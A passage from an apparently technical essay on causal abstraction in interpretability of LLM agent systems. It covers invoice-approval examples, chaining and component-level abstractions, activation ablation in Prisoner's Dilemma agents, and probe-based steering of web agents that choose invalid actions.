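| Approves | Rejects | Holds | Holds |
| Rejects | Approves | Holds | Holds |
| Rejects | Rejects | Holds | Pays |

An experimenter who starts from runs in which both reviewers approve and changes one verdict at a time will see only the first three rows. Both models can then score 100%, although one predicts that the company pays invoices that both reviewers reject. Changing both verdicts at once would distinguish the models here, but a run with many messages, like a prompt with many retrieved passages, has too many combinations to test them all.

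The score can't distinguish the two models because, as Muratore and Mathis point out, interchange intervention accuracy uses only the high-level model's output, not its variables and arrows. Felekis and colleagues define an abstraction relative to a stated set of interventions and environments, which makes the coverage explicit. A report of a score should include both the interventions and the environments.

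Even when a high-level model matches the system on every intervention, its variables may not be the only ones that fit, as with the weather tool's two temperatures and their midpoint and range. Suppose the payer does pay whenever the two verdicts agree. One model could have a variable for each verdict, and another could have one variable for the first verdict and one for whether the two agree. Geiger and colleagues use a logic circuit with this structure to show that such models translate exactly into each other.

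*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an exact match between models doesn't determine where the detailed system represents each variable. Constructive abstraction specifies this location by giving each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. If the low-level variables are the two messages, only the model with two verdicts qualifies, because "agreement" depends on both messages.

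### Fitting the levels together

The payer is itself a neural network, so one can describe the invoice system in terms of activations, messages or verdicts. Two abstractions can be chained. If τ₁ and ω₁ translate activations into messages, and τ₂ and ω₂ translate messages into verdicts, then

τ₂(τ₁(Solve(activations under i))) = τ₂(Solve(messages under ω₁(i))) = Solve(verdicts under ω₂(ω₁(i)))

The first step uses the lower abstraction and the second uses the higher one. The chain covers only interventions that both can translate. If an experimenter sets the payer's activations to a state that no message produces, the result may not be evidence about verdicts. Both abstractions must also group the messages the same way. An account of the payer's network that separates confident messages from hedged ones doesn't fit a system-level model that merges them into "approved".

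*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* adds a stricter requirement for the individual parts. Ordinary constructive abstraction matches the two models' answers to questions about interventions. In a component-level abstraction, each high-level mechanism must also correspond to an arrangement of low-level mechanisms that does the same job on its own:

τ(low-level arrangement(x)) = high-level mechanism(τ(x))

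For the rule "pay if approved", this means that the payer's network must follow the rule for every message the map covers, including messages that the present checker never writes. The account of the payer would then still hold if the company replaced the checker. In their paper, Lorenz and Tull prove which groupings of variables allow this stronger match in causal models, but leave open how often typical abstractions achieve it.

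### Changing activations while the interaction continues

An experiment in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* links an intervention inside a model to the behaviour of a two-agent system. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers compared a model's average activations after cooperative messages and after selfish ones, giving equal weight to both of the partner's possible last actions. The difference gave them a direction d of length 1. Each time an agent chose an action, they removed this direction from its activations h:

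h′ = h − (h·d)d

They left the writing of messages unchanged and let the game continue, so every altered choice became part of the history that both agents read next.

Removing the direction from the early and middle layers had no reliable effect. Removing it from layer 22 of Qwen's 28 layers raised the rate at which agents changed their action between rounds from 6% to 70%. The agents alternated confidently rather than choosing at random, since the average uncertainty of each choice was about that of a 97–3 split. Removing the direction from layer 20 of Falcon raised its rate by 58 percentage points.

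The experiment shows that the course of the game depends on this part of the activations, but not that messages stabilize play by changing that part. It had no comparison in which a random direction was removed during play, and the cooperative and selfish messages also favoured different actions. A closer test of causal abstraction would swap this part of the activations between runs with different messages and predict the next action.

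### Web agents that act on missing page elements

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a common failure in more realistic conditions. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks on live websites, such as finding a certain car, along with a list of the actions each page allowed. Of the agent's 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

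A probe could predict these errors before the agent wrote its first word. It ranked a random error above a random valid action 80% of the time. Shifting the activations along a direction from such a probe corrected up to 85% of the errors but turned 7% of the valid actions into errors. If those rates applied to all the actions, the share of errors would fall from 32.6% to about 10%.

This control wasn't an explanation. Changing the action list from JSON to a numbered list made the push much less effective, so the direction was partly tied to the format. Edits to specific parts of the network corrected at most 8.9% of the errors. The relevant input also varied, since scrambling the action list often made no difference if the agent had used the same page element earlier and could recover the name from its own history.

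Aghzal and colleagues also had trouble constructing matched runs for activation patching. When they deleted the valid action that the agent had chosen, it made up an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs diverged after a single step. This divergence makes it hard to copy activations between corresponding positions, but researchers can still compare distributions of outcomes. The 38% figure is one such outcome, since it comes from intervening on the list of valid actions. The study didn't test a high-level causal model of the agent, so it is evidence that the network inside the agent is hard to explain, not that causal abstraction fails for the whole system.

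### Can explanations of the parts account for the whole?

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that explanations of separate components can't account for the failures of whole agent systems. These explanations take forms that can't be combined, such as important pixels for an image model and a log of actions for a tool. An error in reading the environment may influence a plan two steps later and cause a visible failure only after seven steps. If a system serves many users at once, one request may fail because others are competing for the same resources.

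They also object to Shapley values for components, because a system without its perception module can't run, so many subsets of components have no meaningful score. This is a good objection to deleting components, but a weaker one to replacing a component's output with another possible output, which keeps the rest of the system running.

The paper argues against explaining parts in isolation, but it doesn't report an experiment. Suppose a reviewing model objects to every clause that has changed since the last draft, and a drafting model rewrites every clause the reviewer objects to. Once a clause changes, the exchange never ends. Someone who examined either model alone might find nothing wrong with it, but a causal model that includes both rules and the messages the two models exchange predicts the loop.

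A causal model of the whole system can also address the other difficulties. It compares all components by their effect on the outcome, and its separate variables for each step let us trace an error from one step to the next. Competition between users is harder to represent, because the model needs a variable for the load on the system, and someone has to record that load. Zhu and colleagues themselves call for methods that trace causal chains through many steps.

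Their argument would be a problem for causal models of the whole system if connecting the components changed the components' mechanisms, as can happen with lasting memory or retraining. In that case, the experimenter has to study the components together for long enough to let them adapt.
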